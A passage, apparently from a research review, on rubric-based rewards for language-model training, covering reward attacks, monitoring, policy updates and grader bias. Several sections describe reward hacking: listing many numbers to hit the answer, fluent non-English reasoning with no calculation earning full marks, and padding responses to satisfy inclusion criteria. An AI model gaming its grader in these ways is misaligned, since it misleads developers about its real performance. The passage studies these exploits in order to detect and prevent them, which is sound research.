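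In the example above, the best fit without a constraint is about 0.85 for "friendly" and 0.15 for "agrees with the user". If the second weight can't be positive, the best fit becomes 1 and 0, which removes the reward for agreement and predicts raters' choices almost as well. Gaebler and colleagues applied such constraints to every rubric item except the two on political argument, where neither direction is wrong. Their steering experiments gave similar results. On requests that set helpfulness against safety, the constrained reward also agreed with existing reward models nearly as closely as the unconstrained one did.

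A constraint removes the reward for agreement, but the resulting weight of zero doesn't penalize it, so rewarding friendliness will still make agreement more common if nearly all friendly responses also agree. A constraint also can't correct a grader that confuses praise with sycophancy, or supply a missing criterion. It only helps with a behavior like refusing if the developer fits separate weights for different types of request.

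### Attacking the reward before training

Exploits are easier to fix before the model has learned them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built a reward from five terms: answering correctly, reasoning in the right language, using the requested answer format, finishing within the length limit, and obeying an explicit instruction about which language to reason in. Programs checked all five, so the model could not raise its score by fooling an AI grader.

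Writing 28 attacks before training exposed three exploits in the draft reward. The attacks included listing many numbers in the hope that one would match the answer, and hiding English text inside a block of code. In one exploit, a fluent passage of Greek reasoning received full marks even though it contained no calculation. The revised reward gave credit for behavior only if the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the answer itself.

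During training, the program stored each prompt, its eight responses and each response's score on every term. A researcher can use these logs to trace a suspicious score to the response that received it, but the three exploits were found through the attacks, not the logs.

The attacks couldn't detect a term that never received its input. In a pilot, the reward function didn't receive the language instruction, so the term for obeying it always scored zero without raising an error. A separate plot of that term would make the constant zero easy to notice, while the total would be only a little lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed the program so that it wouldn't start without prompts containing language instructions, and checked after training that the instructions had reached the reward function.

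### Rising scores and worse responses

The separate scores can also look good because the rubric omits what is going wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues examined this in their medical training run with the stronger grader. According to three frontier models, the share of the rubric that responses satisfied rose from 29.2 to 42.7 percent. Seven of eight categories of criteria improved, and safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

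The same three models then compared responses from before and after training without seeing the rubric. They preferred the original model's response on 78.4 percent of prompts, whereas with the rubric they had preferred the trained model's on 85.8 percent. Their average ratings from 1 to 7 show what changed:

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
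| factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Most of the criteria rewarded a response for including something, and a longer response has more chances to include it. Longer responses also make more claims, some of them false.

The score on criteria that prohibited something, such as making up eligibility rules, did signal a problem, falling from 59.4 to 53.0 percent. These criteria carried only 5 percent of the weight, so the fall barely affected the total, but a developer looking at each category could have seen it. The score on correctness criteria misleadingly rose from 36.2 to 39.1 percent while the rating for factual correctness fell.

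The judges who didn't see the rubric also had criteria to follow. They were told to rate five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Such a list matches the trained model's weakness quite closely, and no human raters repeated the comparison. On HealthBench conversations, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but the rubric scores alone gave little sign of it.

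### What to monitor besides the criteria

Comparing the training grader's scores with those of a second grader can reveal when the model is learning to exploit the training grader's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 training steps with a stronger model from a different developer. The check records the gap between the two graders' scores and the share of criteria that the training grader passes but the stronger one fails. Because both graders use the same rubric, they can both miss its flaws. The team training the model therefore also needs some judgments made without the rubric, preferably including some from people, as well as records of response length and false claims.

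An outside test can show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in the medical run with the weaker grader, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. The training grader's score gave no reason to stop, since it peaked at or very near the end of every run.

They also found a cheaper signal that needs no second grader. They gave the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and then measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

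$$\Delta \;=\; \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token, and a value closer to zero means that the model writes more like it would if it were shown the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models scored the responses highest. However, Δ measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger grader, Δ kept improving to the end of the medical run, even though the judges rated that run's responses worse.

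Some apparent progress has nothing to do with the reward, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on random rewards for comparison. With their simplest real reward, the share of responses missing the requested answer line fell from 24.1 to 2.5 percent, while with random rewards it was still 22.1 percent. Accuracy also rose by about 3.5 points with the real reward, but they didn't count this as a gain because changing only the random seed in earlier training had moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points. They also decided in advance to stop a run if responses more than doubled in length, or if the reward rose while more answers lacked the requested format.

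Developers can test their monitoring by deliberately introducing a fault into the grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a grader so that they can identify when the model starts to exploit them. They also explore whether an AI agent can find that moment from the training logs.

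## Changing behavior by editing the criteria

A developer who notices that the forum model's answers are getting too long can double the length penalty in a few seconds. With the invented figures for step 200, this lowers the average reward from −0.60 to −1.05. The edit doesn't change the model, so 90 percent of its answers are still too long, and only further training can shorten them.

According to the updatability claim, developers can revise a model's behavior in this way without collecting new preference labels. OpenAI went further and wrote that developers can update Rule-Based Rewards "without the need for extensive retraining". The argument has four premises:

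1. Editing the criteria or weights changes the reward at once.
2. Training on the new reward produces the new behavior.
3. The old behavior goes away.
4. Nothing else breaks.

The first premise is the most secure. If only a weight changes, a program can rescore every stored response from the grader's recorded verdicts. If the wording of a criterion changes, the grader has to reread the responses, and it may misapply the new wording. The other three premises concern the trained model, so a developer can't confirm them by looking at the reward.

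### Revising a refusal rule

Suppose a user asks how thieves usually break into cars. The old specification tells the model to refuse. The new one tells it to answer in general terms, without instructions that a thief could follow. The developer revises the rubric for such requests, using invented weights:

| Criterion | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| "refuses" | +2 | −1 |
| "explains in general terms" | none | +2 |
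| "gives usable instructions" | −3 | −4 |
| "judgmental" | −1 | −1 |

A polite refusal now earns −1 point instead of 2, and a general overview earns 2 instead of 0. A step-by-step guide that begins with an overview now earns −2. Adding one criterion can make an old weight wrong. If the developer had left the penalty for instructions at 3, the guide would have earned −1, the same as a polite refusal.

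The rubric is only part of the work:

| Part | What the developer can reuse | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prompts | those for "refuses" and "judgmental" | write and test one for each new or reworded criterion |
| Hand-labeled checks | verdicts on unchanged criteria | label general answers, which the old set may lack |
| Weights | those for other types of request | set or fit them again for this type |
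| Examples to imitate | those for other types of request | replace refusals with general answers |
| Trained model | possibly the old model as a starting point | train it on the new reward |
| Regression tests | tests of unrelated behavior | rewrite tests that count a refusal as correct |

Fitting the weights takes little data. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category, with four generated responses each, were enough. They also tested the reward before training by checking how often it ranked a worse response above the ideal one. With their largest grader, this happened in 0.3 to 1.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of request. A developer can use the same check to catch a bad edit before starting a training run.

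The new examples matter because a model that has learned to refuse may write too few general answers for the new reward to reinforce.

Some preference labels also remain correct after the revision, such as those that prefer a refusal over a step-by-step guide. But labels that prefer a refusal over a general overview are now wrong.

### What the revision costs

Suppose the old preference data contain four ratings for each of 6,700 prompts, roughly the amount of safety data in the human-label comparison by Mu and colleagues. A fifth of the prompts are about crime. All prices below, including $2 per human label, are invented.

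| | Edit the criteria | Relabel everything | Relabel the affected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test instructions | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Human labels | $1,000 (500) | $53,600 (26,800) | $10,720 (5,360) |
| Fit the reward and score responses | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Train and test the model | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $57,000 | $108,600 | $65,720 |

Editing the criteria costs 48 percent less than relabeling everything, but only 13 percent less than relabeling the affected fifth. If training and testing cost $1 million, they account for most of the total, and the savings shrink to about 5 percent and 1 percent.

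The savings grow if the developer needs several attempts. Five rounds of relabeling the affected fifth would cost $53,600 in labels, while five rounds of 500 checks would cost $5,000. Edits are also faster. Mu and colleagues point out that a better grader prompt improves every score immediately, whereas changing the raters' instructions may mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. But in Kaplow's model, each revision adds to the cost of writing a rule, and a criterion that changes every month is used fewer times between revisions, which raises its cost per use.

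### Rules added to outdated data

Mu and colleagues argue that their rules are easy to update, but they don't report revising a policy and comparing the model before and after. Their nearest test concerns outdated safety data, which they used both as examples to imitate and to train the reward model. They then ran reinforcement learning with that reward model alone, and again with the rule-based reward added. These are the results for medium-sized models, with two others for comparison:

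| Safety training | F1 | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| outdated data | 87.7 | 0.0% |
| outdated data and rules | 94.2 | 75.2% |
| rules without outdated data | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| current human labels | 85.7 | 93.8% |

The researchers report that adding the rules made the model safer and reduced over-refusals by about 10 percentage points. Their detailed results seem to have the safety and over-refusal columns swapped for some models, which makes the two changes hard to check separately, though a swap would not affect F1.

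With the rules added, the model did about as well as one that never had the outdated data. This is good evidence that a written reward can outweigh old preferences still present in the reward model. It is weaker evidence about revision, because the comparison is between separate training runs and doesn't isolate a particular policy change. The automatic tests also used the same propositions as the reward. Relabeling can clearly update refusal style too, though the F1 score was lower.

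### Policies in the reward, in the data or at run time

A developer can also put a written policy into the training data, as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes. OpenAI added the relevant policy text to each safety prompt and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. It then removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. Next, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that could read the policy. No person had to write or label the answers. If the policy changed, however, the developer would have to generate new examples and retrain the model, which would presumably have to unlearn the old policy text as well as the old behavior.

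The fastest option is to have a model read the policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that decide whether a piece of text violates a policy supplied with it. A developer can change the policy between requests. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, when it launches a model, often starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for models to read in this way.

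This speed requires substantial computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of the total. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger open model did so for 46.3 percent of texts, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2 percent. Scores this low can still reflect fairly high accuracy on each policy, since a model that is right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

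A classifier of this kind can block a bad answer, but it doesn't teach the chatbot to write a better one. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, compared ways of making the chatbot itself follow a policy. In their own method, a strong language model writes requests that would violate the policy. The chatbot answers them without seeing the policy, and training moves its word choices toward those of a copy that can see it. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter model:

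| Where the policy enters | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| in the prompt, at run time | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| in generated examples | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| in the reward | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6 |
| through a copy that sees the policy | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

Putting the policy in the prompt required no training, but left more than twice as many harmful answers as putting it in the reward. The gap was 12 percentage points for this model, and about 4 and 2.5 points for the two others tested. Generated examples made the model almost as safe as the reward did, but reduced its general ability. The reward in this comparison came from a model that read the policy, which isn't necessarily the same as checking separate criteria. The researchers also didn't change the policy partway through, and they leave handling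 successive versions to future work.

The grader in an explicit-criteria reward also reads its criteria at run time, so the first premise of the updatability argument depends on how well the grader applies a newly written criterion. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter safety classifier after a second stage of training had introduced new rules. The classifier's F1 score on basic requests was 0.97 for both old and new rules, but when it judged responses, it caught only about half of the violations of each. The equal scores show that the update did no damage, but they don't show that the classifier is good enough to train against. The classifier had also been trained on the new rules, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a rule it hadn't been trained on.

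### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI made a revision much like the one in the car-theft example when it developed GPT-5. Under its earlier policy on illicit behavior, a model refused requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, as well as requests that closely resembled them, so the result depended on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

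The test under the new policy is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms, but it must still refuse if the user states a clear intent to do harm. In legal terms, OpenAI replaced something close to a rule with something closer to a standard, which leaves more to the grader's judgment.

Much more changed than the policy's text. OpenAI generated new training examples in which the model chooses between a direct answer, a safe completion (as much help as the policy allows) and a refusal that offers alternatives. It also replaced a reward for refusing correctly with the product of two scores:

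$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, each from 0 to 1. For the car-theft question, a step-by-step guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for compliance, so its reward is 0. An overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, and a bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1. Helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation in this product, though enough of it could in a weighted sum.

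To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They then asked reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, to compare the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behavior. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons, and the other model's in 30 percent. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

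In an automatic evaluation on about 9,000 prompts, safety was also better where the user's intent was unclear, but slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior. The premise that nothing else gets worse therefore didn't fully hold, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

This is the clearest evidence that developers can replace refusals with limited answers by rewriting a policy and training on it. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the policy, because the examples and the reward formula changed at the same time. Both models also went through the full safety training, so the experiment shows what a new training run can do. OpenAI's claim about avoiding "extensive retraining" would need different evidence, such as how much training it takes to update a model that already refuses.

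### Criteria that shift as people read outputs

Developers often don't know what they want until they have seen what a model produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs but, as one of them put it, "it's hard to know until you see it," so they had to start grading before they could work out their criteria.

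Shankar and colleagues call the result criteria drift. Some practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and some reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the names were proper nouns. Practitioners could also interpret the same criterion differently. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out, but one person would have accepted "Nike" from a tweet containing "#Nike" and another wouldn't, so the program that checked for the "#" character matched only the first person's interpretation.

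Criteria drift makes it more valuable for a rubric to be easy to edit, since the first version will probably need changes. A developer can change "all" to "most" in a criterion about proper nouns and rerun the grader on every stored response. Preference labels don't show which choices depended on proper nouns, so it is hard to know which labels to revisit.

But easy editing can also lead developers to lower the standard without noticing. Suppose that 40 percent of outputs contain only proper nouns and 80 percent contain mostly proper nouns. Changing one word in the criteria then doubles the pass rate without any change to the model. A developer can avoid this mistake by grading the old and new models' outputs with the same version of the criteria. That doesn't settle whether "most" is the right requirement, which the practitioners chose after seeing what the model tended to do.

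### Old data under a new policy

Old behavior can also return through data that nobody thought to revise. GPT-5.5 learned from its fine-tuning data to mention goblins, after OpenAI had removed the reward that encouraged it. In the car-theft example, the examples that the next model imitates may still include thousands of old refusals. The developer has to find and replace them even if the new rubric is perfect.

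Preference data needs the same cleaning, but the cleaning doesn't always require new human labels. Movva and colleagues made a reward model much more accurate on safety questions by reversing unsafe choices in the Arena data, though they didn't train a chatbot with it. Mu and colleagues used stock refusals to repair their human-labeled data.

In *The Realignment Problem*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic way to update preference data when a policy changes. A stronger language model goes through the existing preference pairs and decides which to reverse, which responses to penalize and which pairs to keep. They avoid a new round of human labeling because revised guidelines can be ambiguous and raters' interpretations drift. The method gives preference data some of the updatability of written criteria, but it does so by relying on a new policy that someone still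 has to write.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* takes a simpler approach, giving recent preference labels more weight during training. This suits tastes that change gradually. After a sudden change of policy, it would also reduce the weight of old labels that are still correct, such as those that mark a refusal as better than a step-by-step guide.

Relabeling can only change which of a developer's existing responses are preferred. If every old pair about car theft contains a refusal and a full set of instructions, reversing the labels would teach the model to give the instructions. Before the model can be taught to give general answers instead, a person or another model has to write them.

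## Whether written criteria remove the quirks of raters

Some labels are wrong from the start. Mu and colleagues had annotators rank responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped a user in another country. Mu and colleagues blame vague instructions, which leave annotators to rely on personal biases. A written criterion such as "any crisis line the response names serves the user's country" could settle the matter for every response.

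The claim that written criteria make a reward less dependent on individual raters has three premises:

1. Differences between raters are mostly error.
2. Written criteria shrink those differences.
3. No bias of similar size takes their place.

The hotline criterion would probably make raters judge more alike, but so would the same sentence in the annotators' instructions. The benefit comes from writing the requirement down, whichever kind of reward the developer uses.

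### Many raters and one author

Suppose that the score a rater gives a response has three parts:

$$\text{score}_i \;=\; q + b_i + e_i$$

Here q is the response's quality, b_i is the rater's bias for or against some feature of the response, such as a US hotline number, and e_i is noise that changes from one rating to the next. A rater who gives every response an extra point does little harm, because the point cancels out when training compares responses to the same prompt, but giving it only to some responses can change which one scores highest.

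If the biases of different raters are independent and average zero, as the noise does, then the error in the average of n raters has this variance:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

The two σ² terms are the variances of the bias and the noise. Now suppose that one person writes the criteria and a grader applies them n times. The author's bias is the same in every score, so the variance is:

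$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

More data reduces the noise but never the bias. The raters' advantage, however, depends on their being biased in different directions. If a fraction ρ of the variance in bias is common to all of them, averaging leaves:

$$\sigma_b^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right) + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, when bias and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point.

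| Scores averaged | Raters with independent biases | Raters who share half the variance | One author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When ρ is 1, the raters do no better than the author. If every rater is American and none has thought about users abroad, a thousand of them will favor the US hotline just as one would. An author who has noticed the problem can fix it by adding one sentence to the criteria. In the middle column, an author whose typical bias was below 0.7 points would beat any number of raters.

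The bias left after averaging labels depends on how many raters there are. If the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT did equal shares of the work and had independent biases, typically of one point in either direction, averaging would leave a typical bias of 0.16 points, and more labels from the same people wouldn't lower it. The grader is a further source of bias in an explicit-criteria reward.

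### A bias that the rubric had no way to express

Gaebler and colleagues added a bias to preference labels and measured how much of it reached the trained model. The task in their test was to read a description of a person and choose which of two jobs suited that person better. Women held at least 90 percent of the positions in one occupation and at most 10 percent in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and pronouns and once with a man's, with nothing else changed.

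The original labels favored the stereotyped job in 52 to 58 percent of pairs. The researchers then reversed each label that went against the stereotype with probability q, raising q in steps from 0 to 1. At q = 1, every label favored the stereotype. At each step, they fitted five neural reward models and a rubric-based reward to the labels, then trained a language model with each reward as in their steering experiments.

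As q rose, models trained with the neural rewards recommended the stereotyped job much more often, while the rate barely changed for models trained with the rubric-based reward. The same pattern appeared in recommendations of films that women or men tend to rate more highly, although the training covered only jobs.

The rubric resisted the bias because none of its items could represent it. One item measures whether a response treats comparable people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. Suppose the labels favor recommending a dental hygienist's job to Sarah and an electrician's job to Michael. Raising the weight on unequal treatment would reward that pattern and its reverse equally.

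Other items could still carry the bias if they correlated with it. If the responses that sent Sarah to the dental office were also warmer, the fitting procedure could raise the weight on warmth, and training would then favor those responses even without an item on gender. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that forcing weights to have the intended sign made little difference, so the protection came from the list of items.

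The comparison somewhat favors the rubric. The researchers fitted it to 200 hiring pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects, which diluted the bias, but fitted the neural models to 400 hiring pairs alone. The restriction that keeps the rubric from learning bad preferences outside its list also keeps it from learning good ones, such as raters' liking for a kind word to a tired moderator.

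### Physicians who share a criterion still disagree

Raters can still disagree when they apply the same written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether a response met one of 34 criteria. Two physicians usually judged each case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

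Very little of this disagreement came from individual physicians being strict or lenient. The physician's identity explained 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent of the variation to chance and to how particular physicians react to particular cases. But their model has no term for the response, so that figure also includes real differences in quality between responses.

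The criteria may already have made the physicians' judgments more alike, but we can't tell because nobody had them judge the same responses without criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compares AI graders with and without rubrics, though on different questions. It reports that the gap between the highest and lowest of six graders' scores for the same answer averaged 0.080 without a rubric, and 0.092 and 0.085 on two sets of questions with one. The graders separated good answers from bad ones less without a rubric, but many of those questions asked for essays, and good and bad essays may be harder to tell apart anyway.

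Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to the test conversations, though missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3 percent of the variation.

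### What a model leaves out when it writes the rubric

A language model that writes thousands of rubrics may leave the same things out of all of them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions on 1,147 pairs of responses. The worse response in a pair often looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Two people independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table gives the share of pairs in which a grader chose the response that people preferred.

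| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

One user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed a response that assumed 3 percent and failed the one that asked. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the response to admit that this was impossible, but the model's rubric penalized the response that did.

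GPT-4o mini did no better when it wrote more rubrics, as the variance formula would predict for a single author. It scored 48.0 percent with four of its own rubrics per request and 46.8 percent with 32. But more human criteria helped Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 75.4 percent with two to 85.3 percent with eight.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that fool a superficial judge. But *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on three broader benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 percent without a rubric and 78.5 percent with one it wrote itself.

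Rubrics written by a model also vary by chance. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes generating three rubrics independently for each coding task. The three had almost the same length and balance of topics, but a submission's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). Averaging the scores from three rubrics would reduce the larger figure to about 0.047, but it wouldn't account for a requirement that all three missed.

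Preference labels can supply some of what the model misses. Using about 36,600 labeled pairs, Sun and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B propose criteria that distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. They fitted weights to the labels, then added criteria for pairs that were still ranked wrongly or correctly by only a small margin. With these criteria, the same grader scored 82.8 percent on the difficult pairs, compared with 83.1 percent with human rubrics and 59.0 percent with rubrics it wrote itself.

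The fitted weights mattered a great deal, since equal weights lowered the score to 64.3 percent. On safety, the mined criteria scored 83.8 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for human ones. Sun and colleagues warn that the model's biases carry over, because the same model proposed the criteria and judged the pairs. They didn't train a chatbot with the criteria. Still, the labels of many raters corrected an author's blind spots here, the reverse of what one would expect from the claim about rater quirks.

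### Graders that make the same mistakes

Even with a good rubric, the grader's own bias remains in every score. Averaging the scores of a panel of graders removes little of this bias if the graders share most of it, as with a group of similar raters. If 90 percent of the variance in the graders' biases is common to all of them, averaging three graders removes only about 7 percent of that variance.

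The shared part seems large. Rao and Callison-Burch's language models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors of the classifier Jev. With a second classifier, 86.5 percent of verdicts repeated its confident errors, compared with the 48 percent expected if mistakes were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95 percent of Jev's. On all seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded levels, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. No panel of graders was significantly more accurate than the best single grader.

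For example, human raters of essays by learners of English put 36 percent of their marks in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models put at most 4 percent there. The raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention, such as how many errors a top mark allows. If so, the four graders read the criteria correctly, but the criteria were incomplete. A developer who saw the four agree would have no hint that they had misread the criteria or that the criteria were incomplete.

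Graders can also differ in strictness when the wording is clear. One medical ethics rubric in *Judging the Judges* (2026) required responses to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o mini gave a response that argued the opposite a far higher score than a violation of an essential item should allow. In runs that paired GPT-4o mini with another grader, the researchers discarded about a quarter of 25,600 responses because the two graders disagreed too much. GPT-4o mini had given the higher score in 99.6 percent of the discarded cases. Leniency toward particular violations affects training because, unlike uniform leniency, it doesn't cancel out.

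### Favoring a model's own family

AI graders often favor a particular model family, a bias that human raters don't have. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 graders on criteria that a program could check exactly, such as whether code passes a given test. They measured how often each grader wrongly passed a failed criterion, and divided the rate for its own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. A grader that wrongly passed 6 percent of the failures in its own responses and 4 percent in the others would have a ratio of 1.5.

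On the coding tests, eight of the 12 graders significantly favored their own responses. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but it concerns rare errors, since GPT-5's verdicts were right 97 percent of the time. On tests of simple instructions such as "no commas", only two graders showed a significant preference. On HealthBench, where criteria require more judgment, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, although some graders judged their own responses more harshly than others'. Using a panel of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

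This bias was considerably worse when graders chose between two responses than when they checked criteria, which is a point in favor of rubrics. But the rubric's wording may not explain the difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference. Hiding which model had written an answer reduced the bias by only about 8 percent, which suggests that graders prefer answers resembling their own even when they don't know the source.

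In training, unlike in a league table, a fixed bonus for one model would cancel out, because all the responses to a prompt come from the model being trained. But a grader's bias toward its own style would still affect the rewards, because some responses resemble that style more than others. Training would reward those responses and gradually make the model write like its grader. Mu and colleagues worry more generally that moving feedback from people to language models could magnify the models' biases, and they suggest measuring those biases and keeping some human data.

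### When disagreement is about values

So far we have treated differences between raters as errors in measuring quality. That is reasonable for the US hotline, since raters would presumably change their minds if they learned where the user lived, but less so when people want different things. Borgohain and Mariathas describe a growing literature in which researchers treat disagreement between raters as information about the task. They also found that physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgment.

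Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a patient with a serious illness. One reply states the odds of survival frankly, and the other leaves them out until the patient asks. Sixty raters prefer the frank reply and 40 prefer the other. A rubric author who agrees with the majority writes the criterion "states the prognosis" and gives it a positive weight, but the rubric doesn't record that 40 raters disagreed.

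The preference labels record the split, but the trained model may not reflect it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the frank reply scores only 0.41 higher, but reinforcement learning still pushes the model toward it on every prompt. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of a frank reply by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that started at even odds would then give the frank reply 98 percent of the time. Averaging many raters would have removed the minority's preference almost as completely as using a single author did.

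A developer who looks at the labels can at least discover the 60–40 split if several people rated the same pair. Unlike an average, a criterion can then make the answer depend on the person, as in "follows the patient's wishes about how much to be told". This works only if the model can find out those wishes, and it doesn't help where one answer must serve everyone, as with a rule on what counts as hateful speech. Gaebler and colleagues concede that neither written principles nor preference data can settle whose values a model should reflect.

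### Sharing the authorship

If one author's bias is the problem, more people can write the criteria. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported proposals into a constitution that overlapped with its own by roughly half, then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other.

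The project shows that a large group can write usable principles, but it leaves much of the discretion with a few people and one model. Anthropic's staff merged similar proposals and reworded them. Anthropic then trained the model using the method from *Constitutional AI*, so the grader's bias remained and the result was not an explicit-criteria reward. A sample of Americans could also share the assumption about hotlines that caused the original problem.

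The voting system was also designed to select principles that different groups of participants could all accept. Statements that divided them, such as those about putting the common good above individual liberty, didn't make it into the constitution. Similarly, but on a small scale, Zhang and colleagues' senior reviewer kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on and removed subjective ones.

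Requiring agreement on criteria is a good way to filter out one person's odd preferences, but it also excludes the questions on which people most need a say. If 1,000 participants split 60 to 40 over whether a prognosis should be frank, a criterion about frankness might never pass the vote. The grader would still have to score frank and gentle replies, and its scores would reflect its own bias.

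## Published specifications and the rewards used in training

People who vote on a chatbot's principles can read the finished text, but it doesn't show them what training rewards. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are both public, so anyone can object to a sentence in them. The objection achieves something only if changing the sentence also changes the model. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organization GovAI, Chan points out that a company could rewrite its specification to satisfy critics and leave the model as it was.

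### From a sentence to a behavior

The 2025 Model Spec asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching, except in some risky situations. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, quote the passage in full. A developer who wanted to enforce it with an explicit-criteria reward would have to take several steps, and the requirement could change at each one:

| Step | Invented example | What can go wrong |
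|---|---|---|
| Turn the text into criteria | "refuses in one sentence", "judgmental" | the criteria omit the exception for risky situations |
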